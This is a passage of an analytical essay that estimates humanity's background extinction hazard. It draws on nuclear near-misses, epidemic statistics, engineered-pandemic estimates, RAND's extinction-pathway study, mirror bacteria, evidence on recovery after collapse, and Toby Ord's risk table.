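Another method estimates the chance of nuclear war from near misses. The *Lancet* commission counted 21 close calls and 22 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. That is about one close call every three years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the yearly chance of war would be about 0.33%. If each had a 10% chance, the yearly chance would be about 3.3%, and the world would have had only an 11% chance of getting through all 21 without a war. This method uses more evidence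 than counting peaceful years, but it still requires guessing how close each incident came to war. Governments may also have kept other incidents secret.

A third approach is to estimate the danger of particular crises. President Kennedy's odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis, averaged over 81 years, alone contribute about 0.4% to 0.6% a year. But those odds were Kennedy's personal judgement of a single crisis, and a war over Cuba might not have become nuclear.

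All three methods rely on the past, and the danger may have changed since. The number of deployed warheads rose by 108 in 2025, according to Dnews. Hans Kristensen, who helped write the report Dnews covered, warned that such increases raise the risk of rapid escalation and of launches by mistake.

These estimates also cover nuclear wars of any size, but only the largest have much chance of causing extinction. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and one in three becomes very large, the chance of a very large war is about 0.33% a year. If such a war has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the extinction risk is about one in 300,000 a year. If the chance is one in 100, the risk is about one in 30,000 a year. The lower risk is below the likely ceiling of one in 87,000 a year on natural extinction, based on our own species' record, but about three times the ceiling of one in 870,000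 based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*.

Ord's estimates imply a risk of 0.07% a year from all causes other than AI. For nuclear war alone to produce that much risk, about one in five of these very large wars would have to kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a simulation in which 1.4 billion people still have food after two years. But Ord's figure also includes collapses from which survivors never recover, and nuclear war could contribute much more to those than to extinction.

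## Whether a pandemic could kill everyone: disease records and biological limits

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the coming century at one in 30, about half of all the risk he assigned to causes other than AI. He put the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000, which *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* notes is roughly 300 times lower. The two risks need separate treatment because the record of past epidemics, which goes back centuries, covers only natural ones.

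### The worst natural outbreaks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give most of the death tolls in this table.

| Outbreak | Population affected | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | World | 1–5% |
| Plague of Justinian, 6th century | World | Over 10% |
| Black Death, 14th century | Europe | Over 25% |
| Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas | All indigenous peoples | About 90% |
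| The same diseases | Western Abenaki, in north-eastern North America | 98% |

Even if 98% of people worldwide died, about 160 million would survive. Losses in the Americas were so high partly because several diseases arrived at once among people with no immunity to any of them. Those diseases could not do the same to the world today, because almost no populations are still isolated from them. Everyone might lack immunity to a completely new disease, but it probably wouldn't arrive alongside others.

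### How often severe epidemics happen

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and drugs changed the course of many later outbreaks. For the 182 epidemics with known death tolls, they calculated intensity, or deaths per year as a share of world population. The 1918 influenza was the most intense, at 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

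Among the more intense epidemics, one ten times as intense as another is about one-fifth as likely (probability falls with intensity raised to the power 0.71). This pattern held for many diseases over more than three centuries, while the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. An outbreak as intense as the 1918 influenza would happen about once every 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around that time, and once every 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which diseases emerge, which would shorten the 400-year interval to 127 years.

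None of these epidemics came close to killing everyone, so a modeller who wants an extinction rate has to extend the curve. An epidemic with an intensity of 1,000 per thousand per year would kill the whole population if it lasted a year. That is about 175 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza. If the curve continued that far, the average interval between such epidemics would be:

400 years × (1,000 / 5.7)^0.71 ≈ 16,000 years

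Marani and colleagues made a similar calculation in a conference abstract. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would happen more than once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year.

An extinction risk of one in 16,000 a year is more than five times the likely upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction from all causes. At that rate, humans would have had only about a one in 270,000 chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Their survival is evidence against the extrapolation, but it is an imperfect test because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, and an epidemic could not easily spread between them.

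The larger problem is that the curve doesn't account for biology. The 1918 influenza killed less than 2% of humanity on the estimate that Marani and colleagues used, so their data cannot show how a disease would spread once most people were dead and the rest were avoiding infection. If the probability fell with an exponent of 1.5 beyond the 1918 level, instead of 0.71, the interval would be about 930,000 years. There is no observational evidence for choosing one exponent over the other.

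*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits similar curves to the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year. It concludes that the curves do not fall fast enough to make extinction astronomically unlikely, but acknowledges that the true curve could become flatter or steeper in the range where there is no data.

Even average death tolls from recorded outbreaks depend on very few events. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticises a study that estimated that outbreaks since 1918 killed an average of 3.3 million people a year. Including the 1918 influenza raised that average almost tenfold.

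*Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (Manheim, 2018) argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Earlier analyses presumed the worst natural outbreaks were less likely than the worst man-made ones, and Manheim objects that they relied on informal reasoning from history. His doubts are well founded, but they concern disasters that kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. A natural pandemic could easily be worse than any on record and still leave more than 90% of humanity alive.

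### What extinction would require

To cause extinction on its own, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infected:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of infected who die)

Some common infections reach more than 95% of a population, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. If a disease infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone who caught it, 400 million people would survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calculates that more than 800,000 people would survive a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some forecasters count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which would require a disease to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

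People who already live far from others would be the hardest to infect, and many more would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. A few people might also have rare genetic resistance.

The disease would also have to outlast every attempt to stop it. Marani and colleagues cite modelling that suggests COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without measures such as quarantine and contact tracing. RAND has studied how physical protection could help civilians survive a catastrophic outbreak before a vaccine exists. A disease that threatened everyone would provoke a far stronger response than COVID-19 did, at least while governments could still function.

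A disease that left nearly everyone infertile could also end humanity, but much more slowly. The youngest survivors would have decades to find a treatment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already died out.

Disease has rarely wiped out other species. It contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Most of the cases that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention are amphibians. The only mammal is a rat that lived solely on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, and was exposed to a disease from outside. Humans are far more numerous, live on every continent, and can change their behaviour when they see others dying.

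### Why deadly diseases tend to spread less

A pathogen can usually pass from person to person only while its host is alive and meeting other people, so a strain that kills quickly has fewer chances to spread than a milder one. Natural selection tends to favour the strains that spread best, which are often not the deadliest. Biologists regard this trade-off as common but not universal.

Some diseases kill nearly all untreated patients, and others have reached almost every community on Earth. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment. They consider natural evolution an unlikely source of such a disease.

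This reasoning is less reassuring about engineered diseases. Natural selection favours a deadly trait only if it helps the pathogen to spread, but a person who wanted to kill as many people as possible would want a pathogen that was both deadly and contagious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that advances in biotechnology might make such a pathogen possible. It would still evolve after its release, however, and milder strains might displace the original. That could happen too late to save most people, but to cause extinction the disease would have to stay deadly until it reached the last isolated group.

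Someone would also have to want this outcome. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any government had tried to build a biological weapon capable of causing extinction, but they worry that in a less stable world governments might be tempted to build one as a deterrent. A few small groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to kill everyone, but none had the ability. As biotechnology becomes cheaper and more people learn to use it, such groups may be more likely to gain that ability.

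### Three estimates for engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no past cases to count, so they estimated the risk in three ways. They describe the results as first guesses that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest figure from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. They consider these answers subjective and unreliable, partly because the survey did not correct for response bias.

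Another estimate covers the risk from research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

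This last assumption matters most. Forecasts analysed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) imply that an engineered pandemic would have a 0.2% to 3.9% chance of causing extinction, which is 20 to 390 times the assumed figure.

The remaining method extends the casualty figures from past attacks and wars. Earlier studies found that the chance of an attack killing at least N people falls roughly as a power of N. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, the power is 0.5:

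chance that an attack kills 5 billion = (5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 1 in 70,000

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks killing more than 5 billion people would end in extinction. For wars, the power-law exponent is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause a tenth of these disasters, and that a tenth of those end in extinction.

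| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 1 in 4,600 |
| 2008 survey, natural pandemics | 1 in 184,000 |
| Pandemics from research | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Casualty figures, terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
| Casualty figures, war | 1 in 2 million |

(The survey rates spread the stated probabilities evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100. The research estimate also includes permanent collapse.)

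The formula behind the terrorism estimate treats every attack as killing at least one person, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that only one of 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. If only fatal attacks count, there has been about one every 42 years, and the estimate falls from one in 700,000 a year to about one in 30 million.

The extrapolation is also much longer than the one for natural epidemics. The worst outbreak in the biological warfare data, from a Japanese attack in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people, and 5 billion is more than 150,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in the power greatly changes the estimated probability. For terrorism, changing the power from 0.5 to 0.6 would make an attack that killed 5 billion people about nine times less likely.

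These objections suggest that the casualty method exaggerates the risk, but it could also understate it. The method relies on past attacks, and those attackers lacked the biotechnology of the coming decades. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call both the research and the casualty estimates conservative for this reason. They add that when an estimated risk is extremely low, allowing for error in the estimate usually raises it. A 1% chance that the 2008 survey was right would by itself add about one in 460,000 a year, more than the terrorism and war estimates combined.

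*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, from a series of critical posts, argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support even for their lower estimates, and that Ord does not adequately support his one-in-30 estimate. Neither criticism shows that the risk is low. If engineered pandemics were the only danger, humanity's expected horizon would be 4,600 years on the highest of these estimates and 62 million years on the lowest. Much of the disagreement about the background hazard therefore comes from a danger for which there are almost no data.

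### RAND's study of extinction pathways

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers examined what it would take to kill everyone rather than estimating a probability. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it using scenarios that involved nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Many of the obstacles they identified would also stop human attackers.

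The team found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to kill everyone, and too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the warheads hit the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This agrees with the famine simulations.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Anyone doing this would have to produce them on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

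The finding on pathogens was less definite. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and says a pathogen could probably be designed to have near-total lethality. The report is more cautious. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle was again that some communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker would have to find a way to infect or kill them after the initial outbreak.

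In all three cases, the team judged extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. Laboratory accidents are therefore less likely to cause extinction than their frequency might suggest. Human attackers would also struggle, because they would have to keep hunting for survivors while their own society collapsed. An AI that could operate without people might not have this problem, but that danger counts as AI risk rather than background hazard.

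The study's findings apply only to the scenarios it examined, and an attacker might combine several of them. The researchers note that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. They also warn that a small remaining population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A modeller who estimates each danger separately and adds up the results will miss these combinations.

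### Mirror life

Most reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone apply to pathogens that need living hosts and that immune systems can recognise. Mirror bacteria might not have either limitation.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They argued that organisms that eat bacteria would probably leave mirror bacteria alone, and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

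If the scientists are right, several usual protections would be weaker. Isolation works well against diseases that spread from person to person, but not against one that lives in soil and water. The trade-off between lethality and spread would also matter less, because bacteria that can grow outside the body do not need to keep their hosts alive. Rare genetic resistance might not help if everyone's immune system had the same difficulty detecting the bacteria. People who escaped infection could still lose their crops and livestock.

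All of this is inference, and mirror bacteria might grow poorly outside a laboratory. But the only direct test would be to build one, which the scientists want to prevent. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and several of them had previously worked towards it. In June 2025, researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, though its recommendations do not bind governments.

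A constant yearly hazard is a poor model of the risk from mirror bacteria. The risk is zero until someone makes a mirror bacterium, and it could stay at zero if every capable laboratory refrains. If one laboratory does make it, a single release might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the organism could remain in the environment permanently.

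## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse: historical and archaeological evidence

Most of the wars and pandemics considered so far would leave survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of people, because it would also rule out every future generation. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites this argument as the reason recovery matters. If the remaining 1% never rebuilt, a catastrophe that killed 99% could be nearly as bad as extinction, and a background hazard that counted only immediate extinction would be too low.

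### The recovery term

A catastrophe with survivors adds to the hazard only if they later die out or never rebuild:

effective hazard = yearly rate of catastrophes × [chance of direct extinction + chance of survival × chance of no recovery]

The very large nuclear war considered earlier, which happens once every 300 years on average and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, adds one in 300,000 a year through direct extinction. If survivors also have a 5% chance of never recovering, the effective hazard is:

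(1/300) × [0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05] ≈ 1 in 5,900 a year

Failed recovery accounts for 98% of that. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, Ord reports that some people put the chance of recovery from a collapse at 99.9%, while others put it at 10%. The table applies both estimates to the same war.

| Chance that survivors never recover | Effective hazard per year | Share from failed recovery |
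|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 150,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 27,000 | 91% |
| 5% | 1 in 5,900 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 in 330 | 99.9% |

The hazard varies by a factor of about 450 even though the frequency and deadliness of the war stay the same. But the 90% figure is too high for an ordinary nuclear war, because Ord is discussing a collapse that leaves no civilisation anywhere, as 15,000 years ago. He finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could cause that. The chance of no recovery after a war is the chance of such a collapse multiplied by the chance that it is permanent.

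In Growiec and Prettner's model, a collapse that left survivors at bare subsistence for ever would be as great a loss as extinction, because a life at that level adds nothing to welfare. Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe if the survivors are more likely to go extinct than to regain civilisation.

### Plagues, fallen empires and radiocarbon dates

Historians have many collapses to study, but few resemble the one in the formula. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A state can collapse in this sense while most of its people survive. Ord points out that the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlasted the fall of Rome, which did not affect China or the Americas. The city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s,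 about 1,400 years later, according to the video channel A Happier World's summary of the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

The Black Death is a better test of sudden mass death. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, yet Europe's population recovered within two centuries and its technology kept developing. Some historians credit the plague with helping to cause the Industrial Revolution, because survivors each had more resources and could demand higher wages. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez notes that the economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this, because he found that the gains disappeared within a century.

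The plague left buildings, farmland and most skills intact. No recorded disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, and the nearest case to a 90% loss is the spread of European diseases among the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Conquest continued alongside those epidemics, so what followed is weak evidence of how survivors would do if left alone.

Riris and colleagues used the number of radiocarbon-dated archaeological remains as a rough measure of population over the past 30,000 years, and looked for periods when a region fell below its long-term trend. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) reports that most of these downturns lasted 100 to 500 years and the longest about 2,000. Populations that suffered more frequent downturns recovered faster, which is worrying because industrial civilisation has never had to recover from one. The declines were also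 regional, so people from neighbouring areas could move in, bringing seeds, animals and skills. After a global collapse, there might be no unaffected neighbours.

### How few people could restart humanity

Humanity's possible recovery from a far worse crash in prehistory is weak evidence that civilisation would recover from a collapse. In 2023, a team of geneticists inferred from the genomes of living people that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. (The total population would have been larger, since not everyone breeds.) Other geneticists have since argued that this bottleneck is probably an artefact of the statistical method. Even if it was real, it shows only that a small population of hunter-gatherers, who already knew how to live without cities, can last a long time. It doesn't show how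 likely they were to survive, because nobody would be here to study them if they had died out.

Ashkenazi Jews are a more recent and less disputed example. In a separate study of whether collapse would lead directly to extinction, Rodriguez reports that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew quickly despite high rates of some inherited diseases, which shows that a few hundred founders can be enough genetically. But they lived among much larger populations and could trade with them, so their case doesn't show that a few hundred people could survive alone.

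Rodriguez estimates that the minimum viable population, the fewest people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would be at greater risk of extinction, but not certain to die out. Running a modern economy takes far more people. Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book on space settlement, says the lowest estimate he found for an economically independent settlement on Mars was 100,000 people, assuming big advances in robotics. Survivors on Earth would have air, soil and scrap metal, but a community large enough to avoid inbreeding could still be much too small to make its own machine tools.

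The number of separate groups of survivors could matter more than the total number of survivors. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors living in groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that every group dies out is about 0.03% if there are 800 groups of 10,000, but 92% if there are eight groups of a million. She finds a 99% chance of dying out implausible for a group of a million, since it would mean that almost no one in it could learn to farm or fish. She also acknowledges that disasters striking every group at once would make extinction more likely in both cases.

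Her best guess is that extinction would become more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, a loss of at least 99.999% of humanity. She expects a violent period in which many others would die, after which leftover supplies would last the remaining people between a year and a decade or more. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them would need no new skills.

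Stranded groups have failed to survive before. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit lived, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved this and other lost expeditions, but someone who has read how to hunt seals may still be unable to catch one. She also says that she spent only two or three hours researching whether survivors could farm in a nuclear winter, and that her estimates of food stocks are very rough.

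The philosopher Nick Beckstead similarly argued that purpose-built refuges would make the difference in only a few scenarios, partly because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing bunkers already offer similar protection. That existing protection is a reason for optimism about survival, but it also means that spending on refuges may lower the hazard less than one might hope.

Population could then rebound quickly. Rodriguez calculates that a tenfold increase would take about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, 2.2% a year, and about 240 years at 1%, which she associates with farming societies. Farming societies mostly grew far more slowly than that. The world's population rose from about 80 million in 2500 BC to about a billion in 1800, an average of 0.06% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly 4,000 years. Survivors who understood germs and had plenty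 of empty farmland should grow in number faster, though it is hard to say by how much.

### How long rebuilding might take

Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate became warm and stable, about 11,700 years ago. Ord adds that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, which makes a 10% chance of its return look too low. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, but Rodriguez argues that this is weak evidence of how likely industrialisation is, because by the eighteenth century the world was so connected that other countries would copy the first to industrialise before they could do it independently. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

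Jehn adds up the lengths of three historical stages: about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 from there to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industry. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This assumes favourable conditions throughout, and *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for most of its history.

Rodriguez starts by assuming that industry takes 10,000 years to develop after farming, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then estimates how much faster industry would develop after a collapse.

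| What survivors inherit | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mainly from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster than the first attempt. It would take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one. The range depends mostly on institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the second attempt could be anywhere from about half as fast as the first to nine times faster.

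The chance of failure then depends on how dangerous the wait is. Rodriguez's figures treat recovery and natural extinction as a race, each with a constant chance of arriving in any year. If recovery takes T years on average and the hazard in the meantime is m:

chance of no recovery = mT / (1 + mT)

With Jehn's recovery time of 5,000 years, the chance of extinction before recovery is 0.6% at a natural hazard of one in 870,000 a year, 5.4% at one in 87,000, and 26% at one in 14,000. These hazards are upper bounds based on how long humans have survived, so the true chance is probably lower, unless a small, poor population is much easier to wipe out than the human species has been on average.

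The formula assumes that survivors will recover if they have enough time, so the risk of a permanent obstacle would have to be added separately. A 5% chance of such an obstacle would matter about as much as the risk, at the middle rate, that survivors die out before they recover. Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020, and now considers lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

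### Rebuilding without easy fuel

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and much of the world's most accessible coal and oil is gone. According to A Happier World, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise if coal became hard to reach. It still predicts recovery after the loss of 99% of humanity, because machines, buildings and written knowledge would remain and some survivors would have critical skills.

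At present there is enough coal. Rodriguez notes that one surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, agrees that open-cast mining could still reach plenty of coal. He is less hopeful about oil, since most of what remains is hard to extract. Survivors would also have to live near a mine or trade with people who did.

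Charcoal could replace coal in many uses. It burns hotter, and Brazil already smelts much of its steel with it. Making charcoal on a large scale takes a lot of land, but after a collapse there would be fewer people to feed, and forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two. Dartnell expects this advantage to fade as the population recovers. Wood was running short near English towns by the Elizabethan age, and its rising price was one reason people turned to coal.

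Wind and water could supply electricity to anyone who knew how to build a generator. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little more than the energy used to support the average European. Scaling this up to a whole economy would be slow, and smelting metal or making cement also requires intense heat.

Ores are less of a problem, because industry has already dug up and refined enormous quantities of metal. Jehn points out that survivors could melt down metal from ruins. Some chemicals would take more work to obtain. For example, most of the easily accessible volcanic sulphur is gone, so survivors would have to extract sulphur from pyrite.

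The fuel argument will become stronger if coal mining continues for another century or two. In his book, MacAskill gives this as a reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that some remain for survivors who might need them.

### Lost knowledge and repeated collapse

Technology can disappear even when examples of it survive. Roman concrete buildings remained standing, but Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete and did not regain it until 1824. People on one of the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially prone to such losses, because most pupils do slightly worse than their teacher and they have few pupils who might do better.

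Rodriguez replies that modern knowledge is safer because copies of it are held in about 2.6 million libraries around the world. Roughly 80,000 of these libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. They could teach hygiene and crop rotation, but would help less with practical skills such as surgery. They would also be useless to descendants who could no longer read, so preserving literacy through the first few generations would be very important.

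Civilisation might have to recover more than once. If each collapse has a 5% risk of being permanent, humanity has a 77% chance of recovering from all of five collapses. If that risk doubles each time because every attempt at recovery burns more of the accessible fuel, the chance falls to 8%. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or a few, but doubts there are enough for many. The risk need not double, since forests regrow and metal can be melted down and reused, but coal does not form again on any useful timescale.

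Survivors might also refuse to rebuild technology that had nearly killed them. Stagnation would be permanent only if every group refused for many thousands of years, even though any group that rebuilt the technology would gain an immediate advantage. Rodriguez expects such refusals to slow recovery only slightly.

### Worse values after recovery

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), says in a comment on A Happier World's script that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after a catastrophe, says the trauma might favour nastier or less trusting people, though he is fairly optimistic about recovery overall.

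Rodriguez answers that institutions and norms often outlast technology, sometimes by thousands of years. This makes it more plausible that present values would survive a collapse, but a brutal regime that took power afterwards might last just as long. Values might also improve, and there is little evidence on whether they would get better or worse.

A modeller should account for Belfield's concern by lowering the value of each year after recovery, not by raising the hazard rate, because a recovered world with bad values still has people in it. The effect could be large. If one recovery in five led to a world permanently half as good, the expected loss would be 10% of the future's value, twice the loss from a 5% chance of no recovery.

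### What a long recovery costs a planner

A collapse followed by full recovery still has a cost, which depends on how impatient the planner is. Suppose that life during the recovery is worth nothing and that civilisation then resumes exactly where it left off. If the recovery takes T years, the share of the future's value lost is:

1 − e^(−(ρ + m)T)

The table assumes that survivors cannot cause a new man-made catastrophe until they have rebuilt, so it uses only the natural hazard of one in 87,000 a year.

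| Recovery time | No time preference | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 300 years | 0.3% | 26% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 5,000 years | 5.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Planners who agree on every fact about a collapse should still use different hazard rates for it in their models if their time preferences differ. If recovery takes three centuries, the collapse is almost equivalent to extinction for a planner with a 3% annual rate of time preference, but a minor delay for one with no time preference.

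Suppose a large war happens once every 300 years and always causes a collapse, which lasts 300 years if it is temporary. The impatient planner should count nearly every such war as a total loss, a hazard of about one in 300 a year. The patient planner should count mainly the wars that kill everyone or cause a permanent collapse. If 5% of collapses are permanent, the hazard from these wars is about one in 5,900 a year, and including the time lost in temporary collapses raises it only to about one in 5,500.

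The impatient planner's hazard is about 18 times higher than the patient planner's, but it reduces the value of the future much less. At a 3% time preference, adding the war lowers that value from 33 years to 30. With no time preference, the value falls from 87,000 years to about 5,200, or to about 38,000 if every collapse is temporary.

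## What experts and forecasters estimate

Some factors in extinction risk cannot be measured from simulations or historical records, such as the chance that a nuclear war leaves no survivors. Some researchers have instead used their judgement to estimate a single probability for each danger as a whole. These estimates are less objective than a fossil record, but they can cover every part of the background hazard, including technologies that do not exist yet.

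### Ord's estimates, danger by danger

Ord's estimate of one in six is the best known of these judgements. It drew headlines, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) reports that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh mentioned it in a speech. The table gives the estimates behind it, each of which is the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Aird (2020) collected most of them in a database of existential risk estimates.

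| Danger | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Super-eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural dangers except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
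| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Everything | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Ord based his estimate of natural risk on humanity's survival record. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he says this record rules out a natural risk as high as 1% per century. He lists natural pandemics separately because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread, so the long record is a weaker guide to their risk.

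No comparable record exists for the human-made dangers. Ord reviewed the evidence on each one and estimated its probability himself. He intends the figures as orders of magnitude and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also assume that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risks. If it carried on as it does now, he would roughly double the total, to one in three.

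To get a background hazard from the table, a modeller has to leave out AI and combine the other lines. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (29/30)² × (49/50) × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)² ≈ 8.7%

The extinction risk from causes other than AI is between one in eleven and one in twelve per century, or 0.091% a year, which gives an expected horizon of about 1,100 years. Using the full one in six, which includes AI, would count AI risk twice, doubling the rate and halving the horizon.

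The rate of 0.07% a year used in earlier sections comes from subtracting AI's ten percentage points from Ord's total of one in six, which leaves 6.7% per century. Combining his separate non-AI estimates gives a higher rate, mainly because he rounded his figures. With AI included, the separate estimates combine to 17.8%, slightly more than his total. The choice of method matters little, because if every non-AI estimate were off by a factor of three in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.28% a year. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird suspects that even a factor of three understates the uncertainty.

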